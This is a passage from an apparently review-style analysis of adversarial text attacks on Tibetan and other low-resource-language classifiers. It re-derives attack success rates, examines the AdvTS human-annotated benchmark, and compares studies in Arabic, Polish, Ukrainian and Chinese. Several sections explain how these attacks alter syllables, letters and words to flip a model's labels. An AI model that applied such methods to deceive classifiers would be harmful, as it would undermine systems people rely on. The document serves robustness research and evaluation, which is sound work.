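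Li and colleagues report that DAAttacker, which has access to the model's weights, changed over 90% of labels on several of these classifiers. It beat TSAttacker, and they also compared it with DeepWordBug, an English attack that edits letters. They did not compare it with TSTricker, which has no access to the weights and changed more than 90% of labels on every model it attacked. DAAttacker concentrates on the four syllables it ranks as most important, while TSTricker can work through the whole text, and this difference may matter more than access to the weights.

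Li and colleagues also tested each of DAAttacker's six kinds of edit separately on titles. Replacing a syllable with one that has a similar vector, swapping two syllables, and swapping two letters worked best. Keyboard errors and inserted letters did poorly alone, but combinations that included them reached about 90%.

In the same study, Li and colleagues raised the minimum similarity required between altered and original titles. The attack success rate barely changed at thresholds up to 0.85, which they take as a sign that most altered titles kept their core meaning. This is weak evidence, because even a title with an unrelated syllable or a swap can score above 0.85.

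### Long documents

News documents average 689 syllables, so an attacker has far more syllables to choose from than in a title. TSAttacker still changed slightly fewer labels on documents than on titles. Against the base CINO model, it replaced about 39 syllables per document, or 6% of the text, compared with 10% of a title.

A long article about tourism gives the classifier many clues to its topic, and the search works poorly when clues are repeated. Models with XLM-R's design also read at most 512 tokens at once, so the end of a long article may never have reached the classifier. Replacing syllables there would then have had no effect.

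Thirty-nine replacements are also hard to overlook, even in a long text. A smaller percentage of the text is altered in the documents than in the titles, but someone reading a whole article would find a wrong syllable every line or two.

### What the success rate counts

Studies of attacks on English text usually count an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the text correctly beforehand. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) defines success this way, and *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) notes that earlier studies usually attacked a sample of correctly classified texts, typically 1,000. The Tibetan classifiers mislabel a quarter to a third of the texts before any attack, so many of the "successes" are texts they had already mislabeled.

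For sentiment, the published figures are enough to separate the two groups. With only two labels, every change turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. Let $c$ be the share of all texts that went from right to wrong, and $r$ the share that went from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{success rate} = c + r, \qquad \text{accuracy drop} = c - r$$

and adding the two gives

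$$c = \frac{\text{success rate} + \text{accuracy drop}}{2}$$

For TSAttacker against the base CINO, the share of sentences that went from correct to incorrect is $(0.638 + 0.224)/2 = 0.431$. Out of 1,000 sentences, the attack overturned 431 correct answers and corrected 207 mistakes. The classifier originally had 743 right, so it lost 58% of its correct answers. This 58%, which is lower than the published 63.8%, is the figure to compare with an English success rate.

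The attack changed 207 of the 257 wrong answers, or 81%. Wrong answers were easier to change than correct ones, probably because the classifier was less sure of them. Including wrong answers therefore raises the success rate, especially for less accurate classifiers.

The same calculation works for the other victim models, although Cao and colleagues do not report the test accuracy of Tibetan-BERT or the small CINO. The TSTricker results confine it to a narrow range. Against Tibetan-BERT, the syllable version overturned 641 correct answers and corrected 333 mistakes, so the model must have classified between 641 and 667 sentences correctly before the attack.

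| Sentiment victim | Right before attack, of 1,000 | Overturned by TSAttacker | Overturned by TSTricker, syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan-BERT | 641–667 | 419 (63–65%) | 641 (96–100%) |
| CINO small | 704–726 | 445 (61–63%) | 704 (97–100%) |
| CINO base | 743 | 431 (58%) | 730 (98%) |
| CINO large | 776 | about 461 (59%) | 729 (94%) |

(The published figures for TSAttacker on the large CINO give 461.5 sentences, so one of them must be slightly off.)

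Tibetan-BERT had the smallest accuracy drop of the four models under TSAttacker, 15.7 points, but it lost a larger share of its correct answers than the base or large CINO did. Its accuracy fell less because it had more mistakes for the attack to correct by accident.

Accuracy after an attack can be misleading in the same way. Under the syllable version of TSTricker, the base and large CINO models both ended at 27.0%. The base model kept 13 of its original correct answers, and the rest of its score came from the attack correcting all 257 of its original mistakes. The large model kept 47 of its original correct answers.

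### Titles allow only a range

When a classifier chooses among twelve topics, an attack can also change one wrong answer to another, so there are three unknowns but only two published figures.

The results still imply that TSAttacker overturned between 64% and 84% of the base CINO's correct answers on titles. The attack changed 76.1% of the model's title labels, and 32.7% of those labels were wrong before the attack. The lower limit assumes that the attack changed every wrong label, so the correct answers it overturned make up the remaining 43.4% of all titles. The upper limit assumes that it never changed one wrong label to another, in which case the two-label formula applies and gives $(0.7605 + 0.3646)/2 = 0.563$ of all titles.

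The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range. If wrong answers were at least as easy to flip as correct ones, as they were on sentiment, the attack flipped at most 76% of correct answers, which is its overall success rate.

The syllable version of TSTricker changed the base CINO model's predictions for 926 of 927 titles, so at most one originally correct answer survived. The model still classified 122 titles correctly after the attack, an accuracy of 13.2%, but it had misclassified at least 121 of them before.

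Publishing one more count would settle the matter. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) counts three kinds of change separately. In one test, the researchers translated the label descriptions from English to Vietnamese, and the GLiNER model changed 2,266 of its 2,991 answers, but its accuracy fell by only four points. Of the changed answers, 699 went from right to wrong, 580 from wrong to right, and 987 from one wrong answer to another.

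"Attack success rate" also has an unrelated meaning in research on chatbots. *Disentangling In-Language Alignment and Cross-Lingual Safety Borrowing in Low-Resource Languages* (Huang, Spenpa and colleagues, 2026), written by some of the same researchers, uses the term for how often a model fails to refuse harmful instructions. Those percentages are not comparable with the ones here.

### Comparing edit distances

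Against the base CINO on titles, TSAttacker's average edit distance is 1.64 syllables, or 5.06 letters, which is about three letters for each syllable it replaces. Syllables in these titles average about four letters, so the new syllable usually looks little like the old one.

The averages also seem to leave out failed attacks. TSAttacker fails only after replacing every syllable that has a candidate. It failed on 29% of documents with the base CINO, and if the average included all the replacements in those documents, it would almost certainly be well above 39 syllables.

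TSAttacker's average on titles covers only the roughly three quarters that it could flip, while TSTricker's covers nearly all of them, including the hardest. Against the base CINO, the syllable version of TSTricker therefore probably changed fewer letters than TSAttacker on any given title, even though its average was slightly higher, at 5.34 letters compared with 5.06.

TSAttacker and TSTricker don't limit the number of replacements. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* counts an attack as failed if it modifies more than 25% of the text. Such a rule would lower the success rates of TSAttacker and TSTricker, but the published average numbers of replacements don't show by how much, because an average of two syllables can include titles with one replacement and titles with eight.

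### Widening the pool of candidates

Cao and colleagues ran TSAttacker on all six victim models with candidates limited to maximum angles of 30°, 45° and 60° ($d_{max}$ of 0.1340, 0.2929 and 0.5). The attack did more damage at larger angles, but the paper reports these results only as line charts without the numbers, so readers can only estimate the size of each increase.

The 76% success rate on titles therefore applies to the 45° setting. At 60° the same classifier looks less robust, and under TSTricker it looks almost defenceless. Because a success rate depends on the attack and its settings, it makes little sense to quote one as a property of the model alone.

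The average edit distance may have stayed about the same because two effects cancelled out. A wider pool includes stronger replacements, so an easy text needs fewer of them. But it also lets the attack succeed on texts where it had failed before, and those probably need more replacements.

### Does a larger model hold up better?

Cao and colleagues noticed in 2023 that the large CINO did not always lose less accuracy than the base model or resist the attack more often. From two model sizes and three datasets, they cautiously suggested that robustness seems to be independent of model size. Later figures allow a somewhat better test.

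On sentiment, the large model's accuracy fell by 26.6 points and the other model's by 22.4. But the large model started with more correct answers, and the proportions lost were nearly the same, at 59% and 58%. With 1,000 sentences, that difference could easily be due to chance.

On the documents, the large model kept 42.2% accuracy after the attack, compared with 37.2% for the base model, although its accuracy before the attack was slightly lower. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the five-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

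TSTricker gives mixed results on which model is more robust. On sentiment, the syllable version overturned a smaller share of the large model's correct answers than of the base model's (94% against 98%), but the word version overturned a larger share (94% against 89%). On titles, both versions succeeded so often that the models could hardly differ.

Cao and colleagues later scored the three CINO models on AdvTS, the benchmark of adversarial texts that human annotators had accepted. The small, base and large models scored 56.1%, 55.7% and 57.3%. Those texts came from attacks on Tibetan-BERT, so the scores measure how well CINO resists texts designed to fool another model.

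A large benefit from model size looks unlikely within this range, but a small one remains possible, so "independent" is too strong. Each size is represented by only one fine-tuned model per dataset, and Cao and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the large CINO than for the other models. Some of the differences between sizes may therefore be differences between training runs.

### Restoring the tsheg

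Cao and colleagues also found in 2023 that CINO classified the news texts in the validation set better when they restored the tsheg between syllables than when they kept the original corpus's spaces or used no mark. CINO's developers had used text with no mark between syllables.

On titles, the base CINO model scored 66.2% with spaces between syllables, 66.0% with nothing between them and 67.6% with the tsheg. On documents, it scored 73.8%, 74.4% and 76.0%, respectively. The large model also did best with the tsheg on titles. Its document results are less trustworthy because the published rows for "space" and "no space" match the base model's in all seven measures. This is almost certainly a copying error, so only three of the four comparisons are usable.

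All three results are in the same direction. A plausible explanation is that ordinary Tibetan text has a tsheg between syllables, so removing it gives the model sequences of pieces that were rare in pretraining. Still, the gains are between 1.5 and 2.5 points, and the large CINO's accuracy on titles with the tsheg fell by a similar amount between the validation set (70.4%) and the test set (68.5%), with no difference in spelling.

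The 2026 survey by Cao and colleagues states without qualification that replacing the tsheg with spaces degrades fine-tuned models. The evidence makes this a reasonable guess, but repeated runs would have to confirm it. The experiment also trained and tested each model on the same form of text, so it does not show how a classifier trained on text with the tsheg handles a post typed with spaces instead. That would be a very easy attack and might do more harm.

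### Missing comparisons

The experiments show that someone who can query these classifiers freely can change most of their answers. They don't show why, because they include no control with random replacements. TSTricker tries hundreds of candidates on an average title and keeps the most damaging ones. Replacing the same number of syllables at random from the same candidate lists would separate the effect of that search from ordinary fragility. If accuracy fell nearly as far, the classifiers would be vulnerable to any typing error, but if it hardly fell, they would be vulnerable only to deliberate attacks.

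Cao and colleagues write that language models for China's minority languages are far worse than English and Chinese ones, including in robustness, and attribute this to a shortage of text. They may be right, but their experiments include no English or Chinese victim model, and no one else ran the same attack on a matched one. High attack success rates are also common in English. In *Searching for a Search Method*, an attack on English text succeeded 93% of the time once it had a large enough pool of candidates.

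A fairer comparison is possible with existing materials, because TU_SA is a translation of public Chinese sentences and CINO supports both Chinese and Tibetan. A researcher could fine-tune CINO on the Chinese originals, attack both the Chinese and Tibetan versions with 50 candidates per position from a masked language model, and compare the shares of correct answers overturned. This would hold the pretrained model, the task and the sentence content fixed, although the match would be imperfect because a Chinese character is not the same unit as a Tibetan syllable.

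Nearly every result here would benefit from repeated runs, because the tables give a single figure for each victim model and attack, with no margin of error. This hardly matters for the gap between TSAttacker and TSTricker, which is 20 points or more in success rate on titles with the CINO models and about 30 on sentiment. But differences of two or three points between models are hard to interpret without a margin of error.

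The Tibetan attacks have been tried only on classifiers, not on translation, question answering or search. Cao and colleagues say they chose classification because language models adapt to it readily. Classification also makes success easy to define, because an attack succeeds if the label changes. In translation, a wrong syllable can damage one phrase and leave the rest intact, so a researcher would have to decide how much damage counts as success.

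According to the survey, a single research team produced the Tibetan robustness studies it covers. The DAAttacker study, which the survey does not include, shares several authors with those studies. The team has released its fine-tuned victim models and attack code, so another group could repeat the main experiments and add the random control without training a new model.

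## What Tibetan readers accepted: human annotation and the AdvTS benchmark

An altered text counts as an attack only if readers still take it to mean what the original meant. The attack programs can't check this. They record a success whenever the label changes, so someone who reads Tibetan has to remove the texts that now mean something else.

Cao and colleagues built a system, HITL-GAT (human-in-the-loop generation of adversarial texts), and presented it at a computational linguistics conference in Mumbai in December 2025. They used it to produce AdvTS, the first benchmark of Tibetan adversarial texts checked by human annotators. AdvTS contains 345 altered news titles and 248 altered sentiment sentences.

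### How the system works

HITL-GAT needs two pretrained models, one to attack and one to test. The user fine-tunes both on the same labelled data and runs every available attack against the first. A program discards the texts that changed too much, and annotators judge the rest. The user then tests the second model on the texts the annotators accepted.

In the Tibetan case study, Cao and colleagues attacked Tibetan-BERT with TSAttacker, TSTricker and TSCheater, and tested the three sizes of CINO. The annotators only had to judge texts, which took far less work than an earlier English project in which people wrote misleading questions themselves.

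The user repeats the steps whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears. A new model may resist texts that fooled an old one, so a benchmark that never changes becomes easier over time. Cao and colleagues have in mind AdvGLUE, the best-known English benchmark of this kind. Wang, Xu and colleagues built it by attacking BERT and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021). *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests for large language models, still included 576 AdvGLUE prompts.

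AdvTS itself comes from a single round. The December 2025 paper gives the same numbers of texts as the TSCheater study did in 2024.

### The filter and the scale

The program keeps a text only if the attack edited at most a tenth of its letters:

$$\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{text length}} \le 0.1$$

This allows six edits in an average title of 64 letters and ten in an average sentiment sentence of 108. Cao and colleagues chose edit distance because cosine similarity barely differed between the attacks. (The TSCheater study describes the filter the other way round, as removing texts below 0.1, which is evidently a slip.)

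The filter favours small changes in spelling. TSAttacker edits about three letters for each syllable it replaces, so an average title can pass with two replacements, but a title of 25 letters would usually fail with one. A perfect synonym can fail because its spelling is too different. A one-letter change that reverses the meaning passes, so the annotators have to catch it.

Three annotators from Tibet University saw each remaining text next to its original and scored it from 1 to 5:

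| Score | Verdict | What the annotator notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definite reject | An immediately obvious, significant change in appearance or meaning |
| 2 | Reject | An immediately obvious change in appearance or meaning |
| 3 | Marginal | An immediately obvious change, but not a large one |
| 4 | Accept | Only a slight change, after five seconds of careful looking or thinking |
| 5 | Definite accept | After five seconds, no change in appearance, or no change in meaning |

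A text entered AdvTS only if all three annotators gave it a 4 or a 5. This rule is strict, because a text that 80% of readers would accept has only a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of being accepted by all three of a randomly chosen group. AdvGLUE required at least four out of five annotators to agree, and the same text would have a 74% chance of being accepted by at least four.

The word "or" in the top score makes the scale lenient in one respect, because a text can earn a 5 on appearance alone, even if the altered syllable means something different. The annotators also saw the original, so they knew what the altered text was supposed to mean, while an ordinary reader would have to work that out without it.

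Wang and colleagues instead asked their annotators to label the altered texts, and kept a text only if most annotators chose the original label. This directly tests whether the classifier's new answer is wrong. The Tibetan annotators judged how similar two texts were, and their guidelines didn't include checking whether a title was still about tourism or a sentence was still positive.

These two tasks can give different results. The Tibetan verb "to accomplish" is *bsgrubs* in the past and *bsgrub* in the future, so dropping the final s in a headline would turn a finished project into a planned one. A careful annotator might reject that as a change in meaning, but the headline's topic would be the same, and a classifier that changed its answer would be wrong.

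Cao and colleagues don't report how many texts passed the filter to reach the annotators, or how often the annotators agreed. Still, few researchers in this field consult readers. In their 2026 survey of 140 publications, Cao and colleagues class only two as human-centred, including HITL-GAT.

### How many texts survived

The syllable version of TSTricker changed Tibetan-BERT's label on 99.7% of 927 titles, or about 924. Of those altered titles, 19 (about 2%) entered the AdvTS benchmark.

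| Attack on Tibetan-BERT | Title labels changed | Titles kept | Yield | Sentence labels changed | Sentences kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 750 | 89 | 11.9% | 681 | 78 | 11.5% |
| TSTricker, syllables | 924 | 19 | 2.1% | 974 | 10 | 1.0% |
| TSTricker, words | 923 | 11 | 1.2% | 939 | 9 | 1.0% |
| TSCheater, syllables | 437–927 | 90 | 10–21% | 281–1,000 | 72 | 7–26% |
| TSCheater, words | 466–927 | 136 | 15–29% | 281–1,000 | 79 | 8–28% |

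The figures for TSCheater are ranges because its success rates are unpublished. The drop in accuracy gives the minimum number of labels it changed. The syllable version lowered accuracy on titles by 47.1 points, so it must have changed at least 437 labels and at most 927.

TSTricker changed the most labels but had the fewest texts accepted. A developer who judged the attacks by success rate alone would choose TSTricker, even though the filter or the annotators rejected about 98 of every 100 texts it produced.

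Cao and colleagues conclude that TSCheater does best with human readers, because it produced 226 of the 345 titles. But that total combines two versions of the attack, each run on all 927 titles. The syllable version contributed 90 titles, one more than TSAttacker, and slightly fewer sentences (72 against 78). The word version has a clear lead on titles. Its yield there is at least 15%, which is higher than TSAttacker's whatever its success rate was. On sentences, it is nearly level with TSAttacker, at 79 against 78.

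The same issue affects the overall yield. Cao and colleagues divide the 345 titles by three attacks to get an average of 115, or 12.4% of the test titles. Dividing by the five versions instead gives an average of 69 titles, or 7.4%, and about 50 sentences, or 5%.

### Why readers rejected TSTricker's texts

The filter probably doesn't explain the gap between TSAttacker and the syllable version of TSTricker. On titles, TSTricker edited 4.1 letters on average and TSAttacker edited 5.2, so TSTricker's texts should have passed the filter at least as often, and the annotators must have rejected most of them.

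Human annotators accepted nearly six times as large a share of TSAttacker's successful attacks as of TSTricker's, although the two scored about the same on the available automatic measures. Average cosine similarity was 0.965 for TSAttacker and 0.960 for TSTricker, and visual similarity was 0.55 and 0.57, respectively.

The visual measure is especially unreliable for whole texts. TSAttacker replaces only one or two syllables in a title, but the visual similarity between the original and altered titles is just 0.55. This is probably because a wider or narrower syllable shifts everything after it along the line, so the two images no longer overlap, though readers don't mind the shift.

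The rejections more likely happened because TSTricker's candidates only have to fit the surrounding text, and the search then picks the most damaging one. Often the best way to make a text look less like a tourism story is to actually make it less about tourism. A stronger attack with freer candidates is therefore more likely to change what the text says.

In the earlier TSTricker study, by contrast, native speakers thought that only the word version changed the meaning, and Cao and colleagues concluded that the syllable version preserves meaning very well. The paper includes one title and one sentence for each version, and doesn't state how many speakers took part or how many texts they saw.

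The AdvTS counts don't support such a sharp difference. Annotators accepted very few texts from either version, with 19 titles from the syllable version and 11 from the word version. The word version edits an average of 10.2 letters per title, or 16% of the title, so the filter probably removed most of its texts before anyone read them. Of the texts they did read, annotators may have accepted just as large a share from the word version as from the syllable version.

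### The same problem in English

Wang and colleagues reported that around 90% of the texts generated for AdvGLUE either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Cao and colleagues cite this figure and say they reached a similar conclusion for Tibetan.

The 90% includes texts that readers never saw, so it is not the share they rejected. Automatic filters first removed 60–80% of the English texts. One filter dropped word-level attacks that had changed more than 15% of the words. Another dropped any text that fooled one of the three models under attack but not the other two, though such a text may be readable. Of the remaining texts, annotators disagreed too much about 30–40% and agreed on a different label for another 20–30%.

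Out of 100 generated texts, about 30 might reach the annotators, who would reject 18 and accept 12. Their rejection rate would be 60%, which is still high but well below 90%. The Tibetan yields have the same limitation. Without knowing how many texts passed the filter, nobody can separate the filter's rejections from the annotators'.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 adults read English reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-level attacks, and label each one positive or negative. The readers gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original. They disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

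The results for individual attacks resemble the Tibetan ones, so the pattern is not peculiar to Tibetan. Readers gave the expected label to 86% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, which, like TSAttacker, picks words with similar vectors. For three attacks that, like TSTricker, use masked language models, the figures were 71%, 55% and 55%. With only two labels, 55% is barely better than guessing. However, these attacks also differ in other ways, and AdvGLUE's filters showed no such gap on film reviews, removing about 90% of the texts from both kinds of attack.

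Dyrmishi and colleagues also distinguish validity (readers give the altered text the same label as the original) from naturalness (the text looks as if a person wrote it). Their readers suspected a computer's involvement in 60% of the altered reviews. The Tibetan scale combines both qualities in one score, so a low score could mean that the annotator saw an obvious mistake in a text that was still easy to understand.

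Three annotators is a small number, but it's normal for this kind of research. Dyrmishi and colleagues list the human evaluations in earlier attack studies, and most had fewer than ten participants.

### Similar meaning or forgivable typing error?

Cao and colleagues argue that look-alike syllables tend to be related in meaning, and they point out that people easily produce them by mistyping. The second claim has better support.

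The first fails for unrelated pairs such as *dang* ("and") and *dad* (part of a word for "faith"), but even these can make good adversarial texts, because readers can correct the substitution. If *dad* appears between two nouns, it makes no sense there, so a reader will probably take it for a mistyped *dang*.

Tibetan grammar can help readers recover the original text. Cao and colleagues note that some grammatical particles change form according to the final letter of the preceding syllable. The particle for "of", for instance, is *gi* after ng and *kyi* after d. If an attack changes a final ng to d and leaves *gi* in place, readers can notice the mismatch and use it as a clue to the missing letter.

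The English evidence suggests that readers can understand text well despite typing errors. TextBugger, one of the attacks in AdvGLUE, makes changes like splitting "huge" into "hu ge". On film reviews, the agreement score between annotators was 0.50 for TextBugger, compared with 0.20 for TextFooler and 0.24 for BERT-ATTACK, which both substitute words (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wang and colleagues chose to keep texts with typing errors when annotators still agreed on the label.

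But English typing errors of this sort usually produce something that isn't a word, so readers notice them. TSCheater's replacements come from a list of Tibetan syllables, so they are more like typing "form" for "from". Readers can usually tell from context what the writer meant, but they may not be able to when the altered syllable is part of a name or a number.

This also makes them harder to remove automatically. Dyrmishi and colleagues left letter-level attacks out of their study because people spot them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. A checker that looks up Tibetan syllables one at a time would accept *dad*. To catch the error, it would have to check whether the syllable fits the sentence.

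### CINO's scores on AdvTS

Cao and colleagues measured each CINO model's accuracy on the two parts of AdvTS and averaged the two results. The table also shows the accuracy of the base and large models on the full, unaltered test sets, as reported in the first Tibetan attack study.

| Model | Unaltered titles | AdvTS titles | Unaltered sentences | AdvTS sentences | AdvTS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
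| CINO small | – | 49.3% | – | 62.9% | 56.1% |
| CINO base | 67.3% | 48.1% | 74.3% | 63.3% | 55.7% |
| CINO large | 68.5% | 53.6% | 77.6% | 60.9% | 57.3% |

The large model was the best of the three on titles and the worst on sentences, which the averages don't show. Its lead over the base model on titles was 19 out of 345, which could be chance. The averages also give equal weight to a task with twelve labels and one with two, where random guessing would score 50%.

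The base model's scores in the two columns differ by 19 points on titles and 11 on sentences, but these gaps don't measure the effect of the alterations, because the columns describe different texts. AdvTS contains only texts on which a small edit changed Tibetan-BERT's answer, and many of those were probably borderline, like a headline about a festival that could be "arts" or "customs". CINO may do worse than usual on such texts even without any alteration. If the base model would label only 50% of the 345 original titles correctly, the alterations lowered its accuracy by two points, whereas the drop would be 27 points if it would label 75% correctly.

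Some of the texts may have led Tibetan-BERT to correct a mistake, because the attacks count that as a success too. The published figures imply that 262 of the 681 labels TSAttacker changed on the sentiment task were corrections. Cao and colleagues don't describe removing these texts. If annotators accepted them as often as the others, Tibetan-BERT correctly classifies over a third of TSAttacker's sentences in AdvTS.

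The benchmark also mostly tests look-alike syllables. Of its 593 texts, 377 came from TSCheater and only 49 from TSTricker, so a model could do well on AdvTS and still be very vulnerable to TSTricker. A separate score for each attack would be more informative than the average, and it can be calculated because AdvTS records which attack produced each text.

The scores also cannot show whether Tibetan models are more or less robust than English ones. On AdvGLUE, BERT's average score fell from 85.8 to 33.7, and that of DeBERTa, the best model in the study, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. These falls are much larger than CINO's, but to build AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues kept only generated texts that fooled all three models they attacked, and added examples written by people. An AdvTS text had to fool only Tibetan-BERT, which means that many of the texts may not have fooled CINO.

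A researcher could easily measure how much the alterations lower CINO's scores. AdvTS includes the original of every altered text, and the fine-tuned CINO models are public, so the researcher would only need to run the models on the 593 originals and compare the scores with those on the altered texts.

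## Attack and defence experiments in other languages

The Tibetan studies attacked only Tibetan classifiers, so they can't show whether there is a robustness gap, where models lose more performance under a comparable attack in minority languages than in well-resourced ones. *Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025) came closest to measuring this gap, by running the same two attacks on classifiers in up to 70 languages. It found a clear gap on one dataset and none on the other.

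### The same attacks in 70 languages

Lent sorted the 70 languages by how much data exists for them, classing 29 as low-resource, 33 as medium-resource and 8 as high-resource. The low-resource group includes Uyghur, Amharic, Yoruba, Javanese and Sinhala. Tibetan and Mongolian are not among the 70.

The classifiers had to name the topic of a short text. One dataset, SIB200, contains sentences from Wikimedia sites on seven topics, and the other, Taxi1500, contains Bible verses on six. Each dataset has the same texts in every language, so no language has easier content than another. Both are small, with 701 training texts in SIB200 and 860 in Taxi1500.

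The first attack adapts TextFooler, the English attack that resembles TSAttacker, and takes up to 50 candidate replacements for each word from fastText vectors. The original TextFooler also checks each replacement's part of speech and compares the meaning of the two sentences. Lent left out these checks because many of the 70 languages have no software for them. The second attack translates the text into Zulu and back, then submits the result without searching for a damaging change, so it is closer to a test of how well models handle ordinary distortions of text.

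Lent attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the success rate is the share of correct answers overturned. The table gives TextFooler's success rates in percent for the 45 languages that all eight models cover, in the order low / medium / high-resource. Each Goldfish model was trained on a fixed amount of text in one language. The other four models were each trained on about a hundred languages or more.

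| Model | Parameters | SIB200 | Taxi1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB of text | 39 million | 84 / 90 / 77 | 84 / 85 / 82 |
| Goldfish, 10 MB | 39 million | 84 / 85 / 75 | 77 / 84 / 77 |
| Goldfish, 100 MB | 125 million | 56 / 54 / 43 | 62 / 73 / 70 |
| Goldfish, 1,000 MB | 125 million | 50 / 45 / 34 | 65 / 73 / 70 |
| mBERT | 197 million | 57 / 50 / 45 | 63 / 72 / 68 |
| XLM-R base | 279 million | 44 / 41 / 29 | 54 / 62 / 56 |
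| XLM-R large | 560 million | 39 / 34 / 26 | 58 / 64 / 58 |
| Glot500 | 395 million | 42 / 45 / 33 | 52 / 58 / 54 |

On SIB200, every model lost more in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, by 7 to 16 points. On Taxi1500, only the smallest Goldfish model lost more in the low-resource languages, by 2 points, and five of the eight models lost slightly less. Every model was most vulnerable in the medium-resource languages on that dataset. If the gap came simply from a language having little data, it should appear on both datasets.

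The low-resource average in this table covers only the eight entries that all eight models support: Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Telugu, Kyrgyz, "Norwegian" and "Norwegian Bokmål". The last two use the same test texts and the same fastText vectors, so Norwegian counts twice. The average mostly reflects Indian languages with tens of millions of speakers, and a language with as little data as Tibetan might do much worse. Across all the languages it covers from the full set of 70, XLM-R large lost 53% of its correct answers on SIB200 in the low-resource group and 24% in the high-resource group. On Taxi1500, it lost 62% and 59%, respectively.

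Another possible explanation for the gap on SIB200 is that the attack changes meaning more often in some languages. A word's neighbours in fastText are probably noisier when there is less text to train on. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, found "not good" and "bad" among the 15 nearest neighbours of the Ukrainian word for "good", and decided not to use the vectors as a source of synonyms.

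Lent asked speakers of eight languages to judge ten altered SIB200 texts per language. They judged that 75 of the 80 texts kept their original topic, but that only 29 were both fluent and grammatical. The only low-resource languages among the eight were Haitian Creole and Norwegian, so nobody knows whether the replacements were worse in Telugu or Kyrgyz than in English.

The translation attack doesn't use fastText, and under it the gap on SIB200 shrank to between 2 and 4 points for seven of the eight models. The exception was mBERT, at 20 points. Translation software tends to be worse for low-resource languages and so to damage the text more, which should have widened the gap. The smaller gap therefore makes it more plausible that the fastText candidates produced part of the difference under TextFooler.

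### Attacks designed for one language

Other researchers have built attacks for single languages that they call low-resource or under-resourced, but they don't all mean the same thing by these terms. Lent classes Arabic as high-resource and Polish and Ukrainian as medium-resource, while the studies of those languages describe all three as low-resource. All three have far more text than Tibetan.

The Arabic results vary far more between models than Lent's do between groups of languages. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) ran six attacks on five BERT-style models they had trained to classify tweets as positive or negative. One attack inserted diacritics, the small vowel marks that Arabic writers usually omit. It cut AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to 2%, but MARBERT's only from 99% to 94%. An attack with look-alike letters left AraBERT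 at 0% and MARBERT at 86%.

(With two labels, blind noise would leave something like half the answers right. An accuracy of 0% suggests that the attack used the model's answers to decide which changes to keep.)

AraBERT was trained on standard written Arabic, while MARBERT's training text also included tweets in many dialects, some mixed with other scripts. Alajmi and colleagues think this exposure to messy text explains MARBERT's resilience. If they are right, the kind of text a model is trained on can matter as much as the amount. That would be a problem for Tibetan, because much of the available text is edited news or scripture.

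Paraphrasing the whole tweet, however, reduced MARBERT's score from 99% to 14%, the largest fall of the five. The paraphrases changed 83% of the text on average, and the two automatic similarity measures gave conflicting results on how much of the meaning survived, so some of that fall may be justified.

Mudryi and Ignatenko investigated the same concern in Ukrainian. They replaced the fastText candidates with synonyms from a 15,000-entry dictionary and used software to put each synonym into the right grammatical form. They also adapted BERT-Attack, which, like TSTricker, gets candidates from a masked language model. The worst result was on customer reviews, where TextFooler cut a Ukrainian model's accuracy from 76% to 36%.

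Then they read 100 altered texts for each attack and dataset. They judged only 38–51% of TextFooler's replacements and 36–42% of BERT-Attack's acceptable. In one headline, "Formula 1 teams" became "Formula 1 commands", because the Ukrainian word for "team" can also mean an order. A synonym dictionary therefore doesn't solve the problem, since a synonym for one sense of a word is often wrong for another.

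Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, attacked large language models in Polish. They trained a small Polish classifier as a stand-in (the proxy) and calculated which words mattered most to its answer. They then altered up to ten of those words and gave the result to the larger models. This method takes little compute and requires no search against the larger models, and an attacker who sees only a model's final answers could use it.

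The ten kinds of edit had very different effects. On a cyberbullying detection test, swapping letters for similar-looking ones overturned 49% of the correct answers from Bielik, a Polish model, 37% from Mistral 7B and 23% from Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out the accents on Polish letters overturned only 9%, 1% and 4% respectively. Poles often skip the accents when they type, so the models had probably seen plenty of such text.

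Some of the other Polish figures are of little use for judging robustness, because changing a model's answer isn't evidence either way if the model was only guessing. On a two-label task, spotting unfair clauses in contracts, the three models got 54%, 54% and 45% right before any attack, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared targeted changes with random ones, which the Tibetan experiments did not do. When they attacked one of the small classifiers on product reviews, altering the words picked by the best ranking method overturned 25% of correct answers. Two weaker ranking methods did about as well as picking words at random, and one of them overturned 10%. Careful targeting therefore more than doubled the damage in this test, but random changes also did some.

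Larger models are also vulnerable. When Mudryi and Ignatenko gave GPT-4o texts that had fooled their classifiers, its accuracy fell by 1 to 15 points, depending on the dataset and the attack. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models in the Polish study are smaller still, so these results provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Chinese at 66%, Tibetan at 99%

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification* that CMAttack, their attack on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, has success rates of 33% to 66%. TSTricker's rates on Tibetan are above 90%. The two experiments have almost nothing in common, so the difference in rates should not be taken as the robustness gap between Chinese and Tibetan models.

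| | Tibetan: TSTricker, syllables | Chinese: CMAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Texts counted | All test texts | Texts first labelled correctly |
| Accuracy before the attack | 67–78% (CINO base and large) | 93–97% |
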